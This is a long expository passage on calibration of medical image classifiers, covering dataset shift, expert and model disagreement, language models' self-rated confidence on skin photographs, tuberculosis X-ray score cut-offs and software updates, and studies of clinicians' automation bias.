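A clinic that buys a device may have no labelled images of its own. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) looked for calibration methods that work without them. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: lymph-node slides with a different stain, mammograms from a different scanner, retinal photographs from other places, and chest X-rays, again from CheXpert to MIMIC.

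For a single network, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures to the medical images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten medical images. This improved calibration after a shift on all eight tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with any of them. A likely reason is that a network is often too confident about pictures it cannot classify, so including them raises the fitted temperature. The method adds no computation on the device, but it sometimes made calibration worse at the home hospital.

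Networks that started from a large pretrained model were also better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch, and the researchers attributed this to the pretraining, not the larger size. This may partly explain why the U-Net and the small vision transformer did poorly in the lymph-node study, since both were trained from scratch.

Averaging three networks also helped. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the average, but worse calibration on data like the training data. Adding texture photographs often made these averages worse. Several classifiers that share one set of features, as in the HER2 program, would use much less of an edge device's computing resources than three separate networks, but any mistake in the features would affect all of them.

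### Polyps on which pathologists disagree

A good average can hide bad scores because of shift, but also because some images are hard even for experts. Liu and Hassanpour examined this with MHIST, which contains 3,152 images of colorectal polyps. Seven pathologists had each labelled every image as either a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, or a sessile serrated adenoma, which can become cancer. Liu and Hassanpour fitted linear classifiers to the features of eight frozen networks, seven of them built for pathology, and computed the ECE separately for easy and hard images.

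| Agreement among pathologists | Test images | ECE with UNI | ECE with Phikon | ECE with PLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 of 7 | 652 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 5 of 7 | 161 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 4 of 7 | 164 | 0.150 | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| All images | 977 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.033 |

With UNI, a large pathology network, the overall ECE was only 0.022, but it was 0.150 on the images the pathologists disagreed about. The overall ECE can be lower than the weighted average of the three groups' ECEs because opposite errors cancel, as in the mammogram example.

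Chance inflates the figures for hard images. The researchers divided the 164 images by score into 15 groups of about 11, and groups that small rarely match their predicted probability exactly. If the scores were spread evenly, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.09. Repeating the training ten times, as Liu and Hassanpour did, doesn't reduce this error because the test images stay the same. The pattern across all eight networks still suggests a real problem, though probably a smaller one than the table implies. The correct label is also doubtful when the vote is four to three.

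Their remedy, SCALE, imitates disagreement among pathologists without consulting more of them. It takes the ten training images of each type that the classifier is most confident about, pairs each with all ten of the other type, and blends each pair's features in six proportions, which makes 600 artificial examples. A blend that is five-sevenths adenoma counts as if five of seven pathologists had voted for adenoma, and gets a target probability of 0.73 instead of 1. The researchers then retrain the linear classifier on the real and artificial examples.

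| Method | ECE on hard images | ECE on all images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.191 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.175 | 0.031 |
| Same softened target for every image | 0.151 | 0.030 |
| SCALE | 0.135 | 0.030 |
| Softened targets from the pathologists' real votes | 0.123 | 0.028 |

These are averages over the eight networks, and the AUC stayed at about 0.90 with every method. SCALE achieved most of the improvement that real votes gave. It also lowered the average ECE from 0.045 to 0.036 on PCam and from 0.052 to 0.042 on a collection of breast-tumour images. The classifier on an edge device would stay the same size, so the correction would add no memory use or running time. The method so far handles only two classes, and Liu and Hassanpour did not test it on images from a hospital outside the training data.

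### Disagreement between models

Networks can also disagree about a slide, and *When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses that disagreement to estimate confidence. Its method, CALIFUSE, runs three to five large pathology networks on the same slide, each with its own slide classifier. Each classifier makes one prediction for the whole slide and one for each of several portions of it.

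CALIFUSE first combines the predictions for the whole slide into one set of probabilities, q. If all the models choose the same class, it takes the probabilities from the most confident model. If only some agree, it averages the two most confident models in the majority, and if no two agree, it averages them all. It then computes two scores from the entropy H = −Σ p × ln(p), which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all C classes are equally likely:

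decision score = 1 − H(q) / ln(C)

evidence score = 1 − (H(average of all predictions) − average H of each prediction) / ln(C)

The evidence score falls when the predictions for the portions differ. The final confidence is the average of the two scores. The example below has three models, two classes and, for simplicity, one portion per slide.

| | All three agree | One dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cancer | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 |
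| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Decision score | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Evidence score | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Final confidence | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The decision score doesn't depend on how strongly the third model disagrees. If that model gave cancer a probability of 0.01, the decision score would still be 0.39, and only the evidence score would fall. When all the models agree, the most confident one sets the decision score, so a single overconfident model can raise it.

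Shen and colleagues compared CALIFUSE with plain averaging on seven tasks, including identifying types of kidney, brain and breast cancer. With five networks, CALIFUSE had the lower ECE on all but kidney cancer, where it had 0.042 and plain averaging had 0.034. Its largest gain in a sizeable test was on 30 types of brain tumour, where it lowered the ECE from 0.190 to 0.076. The two methods' accuracy, averaged over the classes, was within two percentage points on every task.

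Temperature scaling might have matched some of the gain in ECE. Plain averaging was underconfident in the reliability diagrams the researchers show, and a temperature below 1 might have corrected much of that, but they applied no temperature scaling to either method. Their evidence on ranking is stronger and more useful for referral. On a two-class breast-cancer task, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.537 with plain averaging to 0.734 with CALIFUSE, and temperature scaling cannot change that ranking. On a bladder-cancer task, however, the AUC was only 0.584, so confidence there was little better than chance at finding the errors.

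The method is too heavy for most edge devices because it runs Virchow2 and four other networks. Small distilled networks could replace the five, but those of Cai and colleagues and of Lenz and colleagues all learned from the same three teachers or newer versions of them. They might therefore make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement less informative. In five of the seven tasks, Shen and colleagues divided patients between training and test sets without holding out whole hospitals, so how CALIFUSE behaves after a shift is unknown.

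### Skin photographs and general-purpose models

A phone app can also send a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask how confident it is. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to list up to three diagnoses per case and rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Patients had photographed the 318 cases themselves, and three dermatologists had each judged the cases clear enough to diagnose. The confidence ratings are part of the model's written answer, unlike the probabilities that a classifier computes from its logits.

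All three models gave their first diagnosis an average rating between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings varied little from case to case. Dolphin and Knowles measured difficulty by the dermatologists' own confidence. The correlation between that confidence and the model's rating was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models gave almost the same rating to cases that the dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard.

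Such ratings cannot support a referral rule. Since they are whole numbers that average just above 4, most must be 4s. An app that referred every case rated below 4 would refer very few patients, and one that referred every case below 5 would refer most. Recalibration could correct the average, for example by treating a 5 from Gemini as 67%, the rate at which at least one dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis, but it could not distinguish between two patients who both got a 4.

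When the researchers pooled all the diagnoses, higher ratings went with more frequent agreement. That may be partly because a model's third guess usually gets a lower rating than its first and is less often right.

The dermatologists are also an imperfect standard. In a subset of 78 harder cases, a dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the combined first choice of the other two only 28.6% of the time, and Gemini's matched it 29.1% of the time. Dolphin and Knowles tested low- and mid-priced models and excluded flagship models because of their cost, so the strongest models may rate their own confidence better than those tested.

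## Tuberculosis X-ray scores and the choice of a cut-off

When tuberculosis programmes start using X-ray software in a new place, they usually choose a new cut-off and leave the scores uncorrected. They call this "calibration", although it changes only the score at which someone gets a further test.

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs, and it kills more people than any other single infectious agent. Many people have it without symptoms, so some programmes drive an X-ray machine to crowded neighbourhoods and offer everyone a chest X-ray. Software scores each image, usually from 0 to 100. People who score above a chosen cut-off give a sample of sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium's DNA, often on a machine called GeneXpert.

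Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software that scores X-rays for tuberculosis as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the six in June 2025, and repeats WHO's advice that nobody should start treatment without a confirmatory test.

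### Software that runs without the internet

One X-ray file takes up 10 to 30 MB, so sending images to a remote server requires a good connection. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide from a UN-hosted organisation in Geneva, describes two products that also work offline:

- CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, runs on a mini-computer called the CAD4TBbox. The box weighs about 1 kg, needs external power and scores an image in under 20 seconds.
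- InferRead DR Chest, from the Chinese company Infervision, runs on a laptop that weighs just under 2 kg. The laptop has its own graphics processor and a battery that lasts up to ten hours.

Either device can store tens of thousands of X-rays and copy them to a server when it next has a connection. The guide also lists four other products that had European certification in April 2021, all of which could run offline.

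### What a score of 30 means

The guide states that the score "should not be considered a probability". An X-ray that scores 40 is not necessarily twice as likely to show TB as one that scores 20. *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a Stop TB Partnership training module, explains that a score of 30 from one product does not indicate the same likelihood of TB as a score of 30 from another.

In the guide's figures, cut-offs vary widely between products. On one set of X-rays from Bangladesh, the cut-off that gave about 90% sensitivity was 34 for InferRead, 60 for Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, and 92 for JF CXR-1. The same product can also need different cut-offs in different places. An earlier version of CAD4TB reached 95% sensitivity at a cut-off of 63 in Nepal and 48 in Cameroon.

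Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, report sputum results by score from a programme that used CAD4TB version 7 in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila.

| CAD4TB score | People tested | Positive for TB | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 39 | 963 | 26 | 2.7% |
| 40 to 49 | 401 | 23 | 5.7% |
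| 50 to 59 | 215 | 39 | 18.1% |
| 60 or more | 639 | 252 | 39.4% |

A health worker who read these scores as percentages would overestimate the risk in every row, by a factor of about ten in the first. But the share of positive tests rises with the score, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that a shifted cut-off works as well as recalibration in that case. The programme could therefore use the scores without correcting them.

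### Four ways to choose the cut-off

Stop TB Partnership's training module describes four strategies, which differ mainly in how many sputum results they need.

| Strategy | What the programme does | Sputum results needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Keeps a cut-off from the manufacturer, a published study or an earlier project | None |
| Reactive adjustment | Moves the cut-off in small steps when something goes wrong, such as too few positive tests | Routine results |
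| Iterative threshold score calibration | Analyses its data in repeated rounds until it reaches a target, such as a set number of tests | Routine results, which may cover only people above the cut-off |
| Full study | Tests a sample of the people it will screen, whatever their scores | Results for everyone in the sample |

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit, sets out the full study. Everyone in the sample has to give sputum because sensitivity is a fraction of all the people with TB, including those with low scores. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within five percentage points, the study needs this many people with TB:

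n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / 0.05²

For a sensitivity of 90%, n is 138 TB cases. If 2% of the population has TB, the programme must X-ray and test 6,900 people to find that many. If 0.5% has it, the number is 27,600.

The toolkit also describes a cheaper design that compares 138 known patients with 138 people who tested negative. But people diagnosed at a clinic are usually sicker than the cases a van would find, and the software detects advanced disease more easily, so the study can make a cut-off look safer than it is.

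Buyers who order CAD4TB through Stop TB Partnership's supply service can have Delft Imaging analyse up to 200 of their own X-rays, half of them from people with TB, and recommend a cut-off. Whichever method a programme uses to choose its cut-off, WHO advises it to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and sputum test results.

### Three cut-offs in Manila

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the Tondo programme with the city's health department. In the first five months of screening, before the software arrived, radiologists in the field referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team later ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a cut-off of 27 would have led to the same share of referrals. The team chose 25 to catch more cases at the start.

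Another limit was that the laboratory could handle only 30 referrals a day from the software. The van screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. Results also had to come back quickly, because many residents move away for work.

| Cut-off | People screened | Scored above the cut-off | Positive sputum tests | Cases per 100 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
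| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 (6.2%) | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 (15.2%) | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 (17.4%) | 4.2 |

After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), which was above the laboratory's limit of 35%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. The evidence for this change was weak, since meeting the limit would have meant about 31 referrals, only two fewer.

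The second increase had better support. After nearly eight months with the cut-off at 28, the team found that few people who scored 28 to 31 had TB. Moving the cut-off to 32 would have saved 402 of 2,218 tests and missed seven of 340 cases, or one case for every 57 tests saved. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter of the total. The team judged that unacceptable and chose 32.

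Carnimeo and colleagues report 633 cases among 14,739 people screened, a yield of 4.3 per 100. The three rows of the table include all 633 cases but only 13,740 people, and the paper does not explain why the other 999 are missing. Without them, the yield is 4.6 per 100.

The programme avoided a serious mistake by checking the manufacturer's number against local results. It did this with an uncalibrated score and without running a full study. At 4.9 cases per 100 people, finding 138 cases would have meant testing about 2,800 people, compared with the 3,994 tests the programme ran that year.

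### Cases below the cut-off

The team had good evidence about how many more cases it would miss by raising the cut-off from 28 to 32, because it had tested nearly everyone who scored in that range. It had little evidence about how many cases it was already missing below 28.

Of the 7,994 people screened at that cut-off, 5,386 scored below it. The table shows two possibilities for this group. For simplicity, it leaves out people the programme tested because of symptoms.

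| | 0.5% of the low scorers have TB | 2% of the low scorers have TB |
|---|---|---|
| Share referred | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Cases found | 392 | 392 |
| Cases per 100 screened | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Cases missed | 27 | 108 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 78% |

Every figure the programme monitored is identical in the two columns, although the second has four times as many missed cases.

Carnimeo and colleagues give sensitivities of 96% for a cut-off of 28 and 97% for 32. These percentages are based only on cases that the programme confirmed with a sputum test, so they leave out people with TB who had low scores and were not tested. The two figures also cannot come from the same group of people, because raising the cut-off never finds more cases.

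Studies elsewhere suggest the true figure could be lower. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, tested version 7 on X-rays from a mobile screening camp in rural South Africa. Its sensitivity was 80% at a cut-off of 20 and 67% at 40, so it would have been between the two at Tondo's cut-offs. In a study of patients in Dhaka, Bangladesh, however, sensitivity was still 91.5% at a cut-off of 44. All the Dhaka patients had symptoms, whereas the South African study, like the Tondo programme, screened ordinary residents.

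As a partial safeguard, the Tondo programme took sputum from anyone with a long-lasting cough, fever, weight loss, night sweats or blood in their sputum, whatever their score, and a radiologist could overrule the software. Some staff accepted missed cases because they expected people with TB to develop lasting symptoms and come back. But 26% of the cases in a 2016 national survey had no symptoms, and anyone without symptoms who scored low would go home untested.

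Thanks to the safeguard, the team had a few results from below the cut-off. Before the move to 32, the programme tested 53 people with scores of 24 to 27, and one (1.9%) had TB, compared with 1.5% of people who scored 28 to 31. Most of the 53 probably had symptoms, which makes TB more likely, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. Still, these results don't suggest that there are no cases below 28.

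Changes in the yield over time are also hard to interpret. Going by the team's figures, the change in cut-off alone would have lowered the yield from 4.9 to 4.8 cases per 100 people and referrals from 32.6% to about 27%. They fell further, to 4.2 and 24.7%. The van may have visited healthier neighbourhoods, or chance may explain part of the difference. But both figures would also fall if a fault in the X-ray machine lowered everyone's score, and the programme would then be missing more cases.

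Raising a cut-off also removes the evidence needed to reconsider it. With a cut-off of 28, the team could see how many people with scores of 28 to 31 had TB. With a cut-off of 32, it tests people in that range only if they have symptoms or a radiologist refers them. Routine data can therefore justify raising the cut-off but rarely lowering it.

One solution is to test a random sample of people below the cut-off. In Tondo, testing one in ten low scorers would have added about 540 tests over eight months, an increase of 21%. If five of those tests were positive, the programme would estimate that it had missed about 50 cases and that its sensitivity was 89%. The 95% range would be wide, from 77% to 96%, but without the sample the programme would have no estimate.

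WHO's toolkit suggests a related check, in which a human reader reviews 10% of the X-rays that the software calls normal. This saves laboratory tests but requires a radiologist, who can also miss cases. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024), in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, propose using national TB surveys to set cut-offs for community screening. These surveys can also miss cases, because they often test only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

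### A new version with the old cut-off

Software updates cause the same problem suddenly. Stop TB Partnership's training module uses preliminary results to compare versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB. The "tests saved" columns show the share of sputum tests that a programme avoids by not testing everyone.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, version 6 | Sensitivity, version 7 | Tests saved, version 6 | Tests saved, version 7 |
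|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If a programme screens 20,000 people, 3,800 of them with TB, and keeps its cut-off at 50 when it installs version 7, tests fall from 14,000 to 9,600 and missed cases rise from 114 to 380. The share of tests that are positive rises from 26% to 36%, so a manager who watches that figure would conclude that the update had improved the programme.

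Version 7 is nevertheless the better software. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran both versions on the 12,890 X-rays from the Dhaka study. The AUC rose from 0.823 with version 6 to 0.903 with version 7. To reach 90% sensitivity, version 6 needed a cut-off of 62 and version 7 needed 50. At those cut-offs, version 7 correctly cleared 73% of the people without TB, compared with 61% for version 6. The scale had changed between versions, since the median score of people without TB fell from 53 to 10.

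Not every update shifts the cut-off much. Between versions 2 and 3 of qXR, the cut-off for 90% sensitivity moved from 61 to 60, and the new version still saved more tests. A programme can't tell in advance how far an update will move the cut-off. Fehr and colleagues note that manufacturers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, and call for regulators to require disclosure.

In the South African data, the AUC barely changed across three versions, but the results at a fixed cut-off of 40 changed a great deal.

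| CAD4TB version | AUC | Sensitivity at 40 | People sent for a sputum test at 40 | Cut-off closest to a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 10.3% | 20 |

A programme that switched from version 6 to version 7 without changing its cut-off would have missed a third of the known cases instead of a ninth. These fractions are based on 99 confirmed cases. The study tested only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the fractions also leave out any cases among people who weren't tested.

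Even careful organisations can attach an old cut-off to new software. Stop TB Partnership's guide lists version 7's sensitivity as 90.0% at a cut-off of 62 and 91.5% at 69, but sensitivity can't rise with the cut-off. Qin and colleagues report 62 and 69 as cut-offs for version 6, and 50 and 44 for version 7 at almost the same sensitivities. The guide therefore appears to pair version 6's cut-offs with version 7's results. In the Dhaka data, a programme that followed the guide and set version 7 to 62 would find at most 88% of cases.

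New X-ray equipment may have a similar effect. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho whose X-rays came from five machines. With CAD4TB version 6, the cut-off for 90% sensitivity was between 51 and 54 on every machine. With version 7, it ranged from 7 to 39. Only 17 people X-rayed on the machine with the highest cut-off had TB, so chance probably accounts for part of the range. The version 7 cut-off for 90% sensitivity also differed by past illness. It was 16 for people who had never had TB and 38 for people who had had it before, probably because old scars raise the score.

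### Smaller models and old cut-offs

Compression can shift scores just as a new software version can, as it did when Kotla and Gomez converted a mammogram transformer to 8 bits. A TB programme that switched from a remote server to a device running a compressed model could therefore miss cases even if the version number stayed the same.

In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks manufacturers who want its approval to describe each form of their product, such as a box, a laptop or a cloud service. If their evidence comes from an earlier version, they must explain why the changes do not affect the validity of that evidence. A programme cannot rely on this information alone, because a manufacturer's tests elsewhere don't cover the programme's local cut-off.

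The quickest local check is to run the old and new software on stored X-rays and choose the new cut-off that refers the same share of people. This needs no sputum tests, and the Tondo team used the same method to match its radiologists. But it controls the laboratory's workload without ensuring that the new version finds as many cases. In the South African data, version 5 at a cut-off of 40 referred 27.0% of people, while version 7 had to refer 33.5% to reach the same sensitivity. Limiting version 7 to 27.0% would have required a higher cut-off and could have missed more cases.

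As a second check, the programme can run the new software on stored X-rays from confirmed patients and count how many score below the cut-off. This comparison favours the old software, because most of those patients were tested because the old software gave them a high score. Any patients whom only the new version would have found are missing from the collection.

A fairer method is to run both versions side by side for a few weeks and test everyone who scores above either cut-off. Suppose this finds 40 cases, of which 34 score above both cut-offs, five only above the old one and one only above the new one. The old software found 39 and the new one 35, so the programme should lower the new cut-off and check again. This method measures the change in sensitivity but not the sensitivity of either version, because people with TB who score below both cut-offs are not tested.

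## Clinicians who see a confidence score

A tuberculosis programme compares a score with a cut-off, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the software. In other settings, a clinician often sees the software's answer, sometimes with its confidence, and makes the diagnosis. A wrong score then harms the patient only if it changes the clinician's decision.

### Pathologists and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure before a genetic test, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Two weeks later,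 the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The AI was a real cell-detection program that did well on about half of the images and badly on many of the others. The screen showed its percentage, the cells it had detected and some example images, but no confidence score.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

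The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 estimates include many in which the expert could not have been misled, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Two other studies allow a fairer calculation. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged diseases of the voice box with help from an AI that analyses sound. They started out right while the AI was wrong in 102 of 800 assessments, and they switched to the AI's answer in 24 of those, which is 3% of all assessments but 24% of those in which wrong advice could have misled them. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer in videos of the gullet. Among the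 70 decisions in which the endoscopist started out right and the AI was wrong, 20 (29%) became wrong.

The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the quality of the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled knee X-rays with AI help, and 15.6% of their answers counted as over-reliance. Excluding the 23 ambiguous images out of 50 reduced the figure to 11.4%, and replacing the original labels with those of independent radiologists reduced it to 7.8%. Some of the apparent over-reliance was therefore reasonable agreement with the AI about doubtful images.

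### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for it in the data from the same 28 experts, using this measure:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Reliance measures how far an expert moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its estimate). An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.51. A regression gave a similar result, with weights of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's.

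Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. But it is worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure, though less far, when it was worse than their own.

The measure probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because the experts never made a second estimate without it. An expert who ignored the AI but changed an estimate from 20% to 30% on a second look would also get a reliance of 0.5. For the same reason, some of the 38 harmful changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates of a difficult image.

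Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI a little more, with an average reliance of 0.54 under the countdown and 0.48 without it. Wrong advice prevailed in 19 of 280 estimates in both conditions. The 19 wrong estimates made under the countdown were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With so few cases, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

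The experts' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two of the 28 had under five years, so the experiment shows little about beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study, 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) made 300 evaluations with AI risk estimates. The odds of accepting a wrong estimate were 91% lower for advanced residents than for beginners. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable group. It recommends adding confidence measurements to their decisions, but says that testing the effect on training would need a separate long study.

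Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, ran the same kind of analysis on experts whose first estimates were wrong. The closer the AI's figure was to an expert's estimate, the more the expert relied on the AI. Experts also became more confident when the AI agreed with them, though this effect was unexpectedly weaker under the countdown.

### Breast ultrasound with the score on the screen

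In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 US health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Each participant classified ten images without help, then ten in each of four stages with AI help. In the first stage the AI gave only a diagnosis, and in the second it also showed its confidence as a probability for each of the three options. In later stages it also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

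The researchers counted a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence. They compared both groups with the stage that showed only a diagnosis. Each p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

| Outcome | Diagnosis only | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
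| Trust, out of 5 | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement, out of 5 | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Time per image | 0.26 | +0.13 (p = 0.009) | −0.01 (p = 0.818) |
| Share of correct diagnoses | 0.738 | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

When the AI's confidence was low, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and spent about 50% longer on each image. High confidence raised trust slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance, although the paper's abstract calls it substantial.

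Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence made people rely on the AI too much, because performance fell by 0.015. The last row of the table casts doubt on this. In the other rows, the low- and high-confidence results have almost the same margin of error, but in the last row the p-values imply that one margin is about 30 times the other. If the two p-values were swapped, the margins would match, and the significant fall would belong to low confidence. Swapping the two changes in performance would also make the margins match, but then high confidence would have the larger fall. We can't tell from the published numbers whether people did worse on the low- or high-confidence images.

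The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of showing the probability from the effect of image difficulty. An AI tends to be less confident about harder images, and people would trust it less and take longer over those images even if the screen showed no probability. The researchers did not record the AI's confidence in the diagnosis-only stage, so they couldn't compare equally hard images with and without the probability shown. They also did not vary calibration.

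In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed student and qualified radiographers bone X-rays with a heat map, an AI diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI's output improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed disease. The displayed percentage therefore did not reliably prevent wrong diagnoses.

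### Confidence that matches the answer

A direct test has to show people both good and bad confidence scores. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) did this with 184 adults and 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw an answer from a supposed AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right, little better than guessing.

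The researchers call a confidence score calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Confidence was medium on the other five puzzles.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8 | 7 |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of answers that made good use of the advice | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Following wrong advice against resisting it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
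| Rejecting right advice against accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common. When the AI gave correct answers low confidence scores, participants rejected those answers more often than they accepted them. Nobody had told the participants that some scores were misleading.

The 20-point gain overstates what calibration can do for a real classifier. In the calibrated puzzles, the AI was always right when its confidence was high and always wrong when it was low. Temperature scaling can't make a classifier separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and a calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.90 is still wrong one time in ten. The miscalibrated puzzles were equally extreme, because the AI's confidence was always high when it was wrong and low when it was right. An overconfident network is usually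 still less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Puzzles are also an imperfect stand-in for diagnosis. The participants had little knowledge to check the AI's advice against, while a radiologist has years of training and can look at the image again. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that people with such training would rely less on the advice. A health worker with a handheld scanner and no training in reading its images may be closer to the puzzle solvers. The stakes were also lower, since a wrong puzzle answer hurts nobody. Each puzzle came with the same advice for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to displayed confidence without noticing when it is wrong, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in a clinic.

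### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested errors more like those of a real classifier. They asked 126 people recruited online whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs, each person judged 30 more, first alone and then with the AI's answer and confidence. They got about 65% right on their own.

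The misuse rate in the table measures reliance on wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures rejection of right advice. The last column comes from a second experiment, with 126 people. The researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and gave them feedback during practice.

| AI's average confidence | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy | Gain after explanation and feedback |
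|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People did better with all three AIs, but they lost about 40% of the benefit when the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low. With calibrated confidence, people and AI together got about 77% right, more than either got alone. A ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy is not unusual, and the deep network that Guo and colleagues tested had a larger one before temperature scaling.

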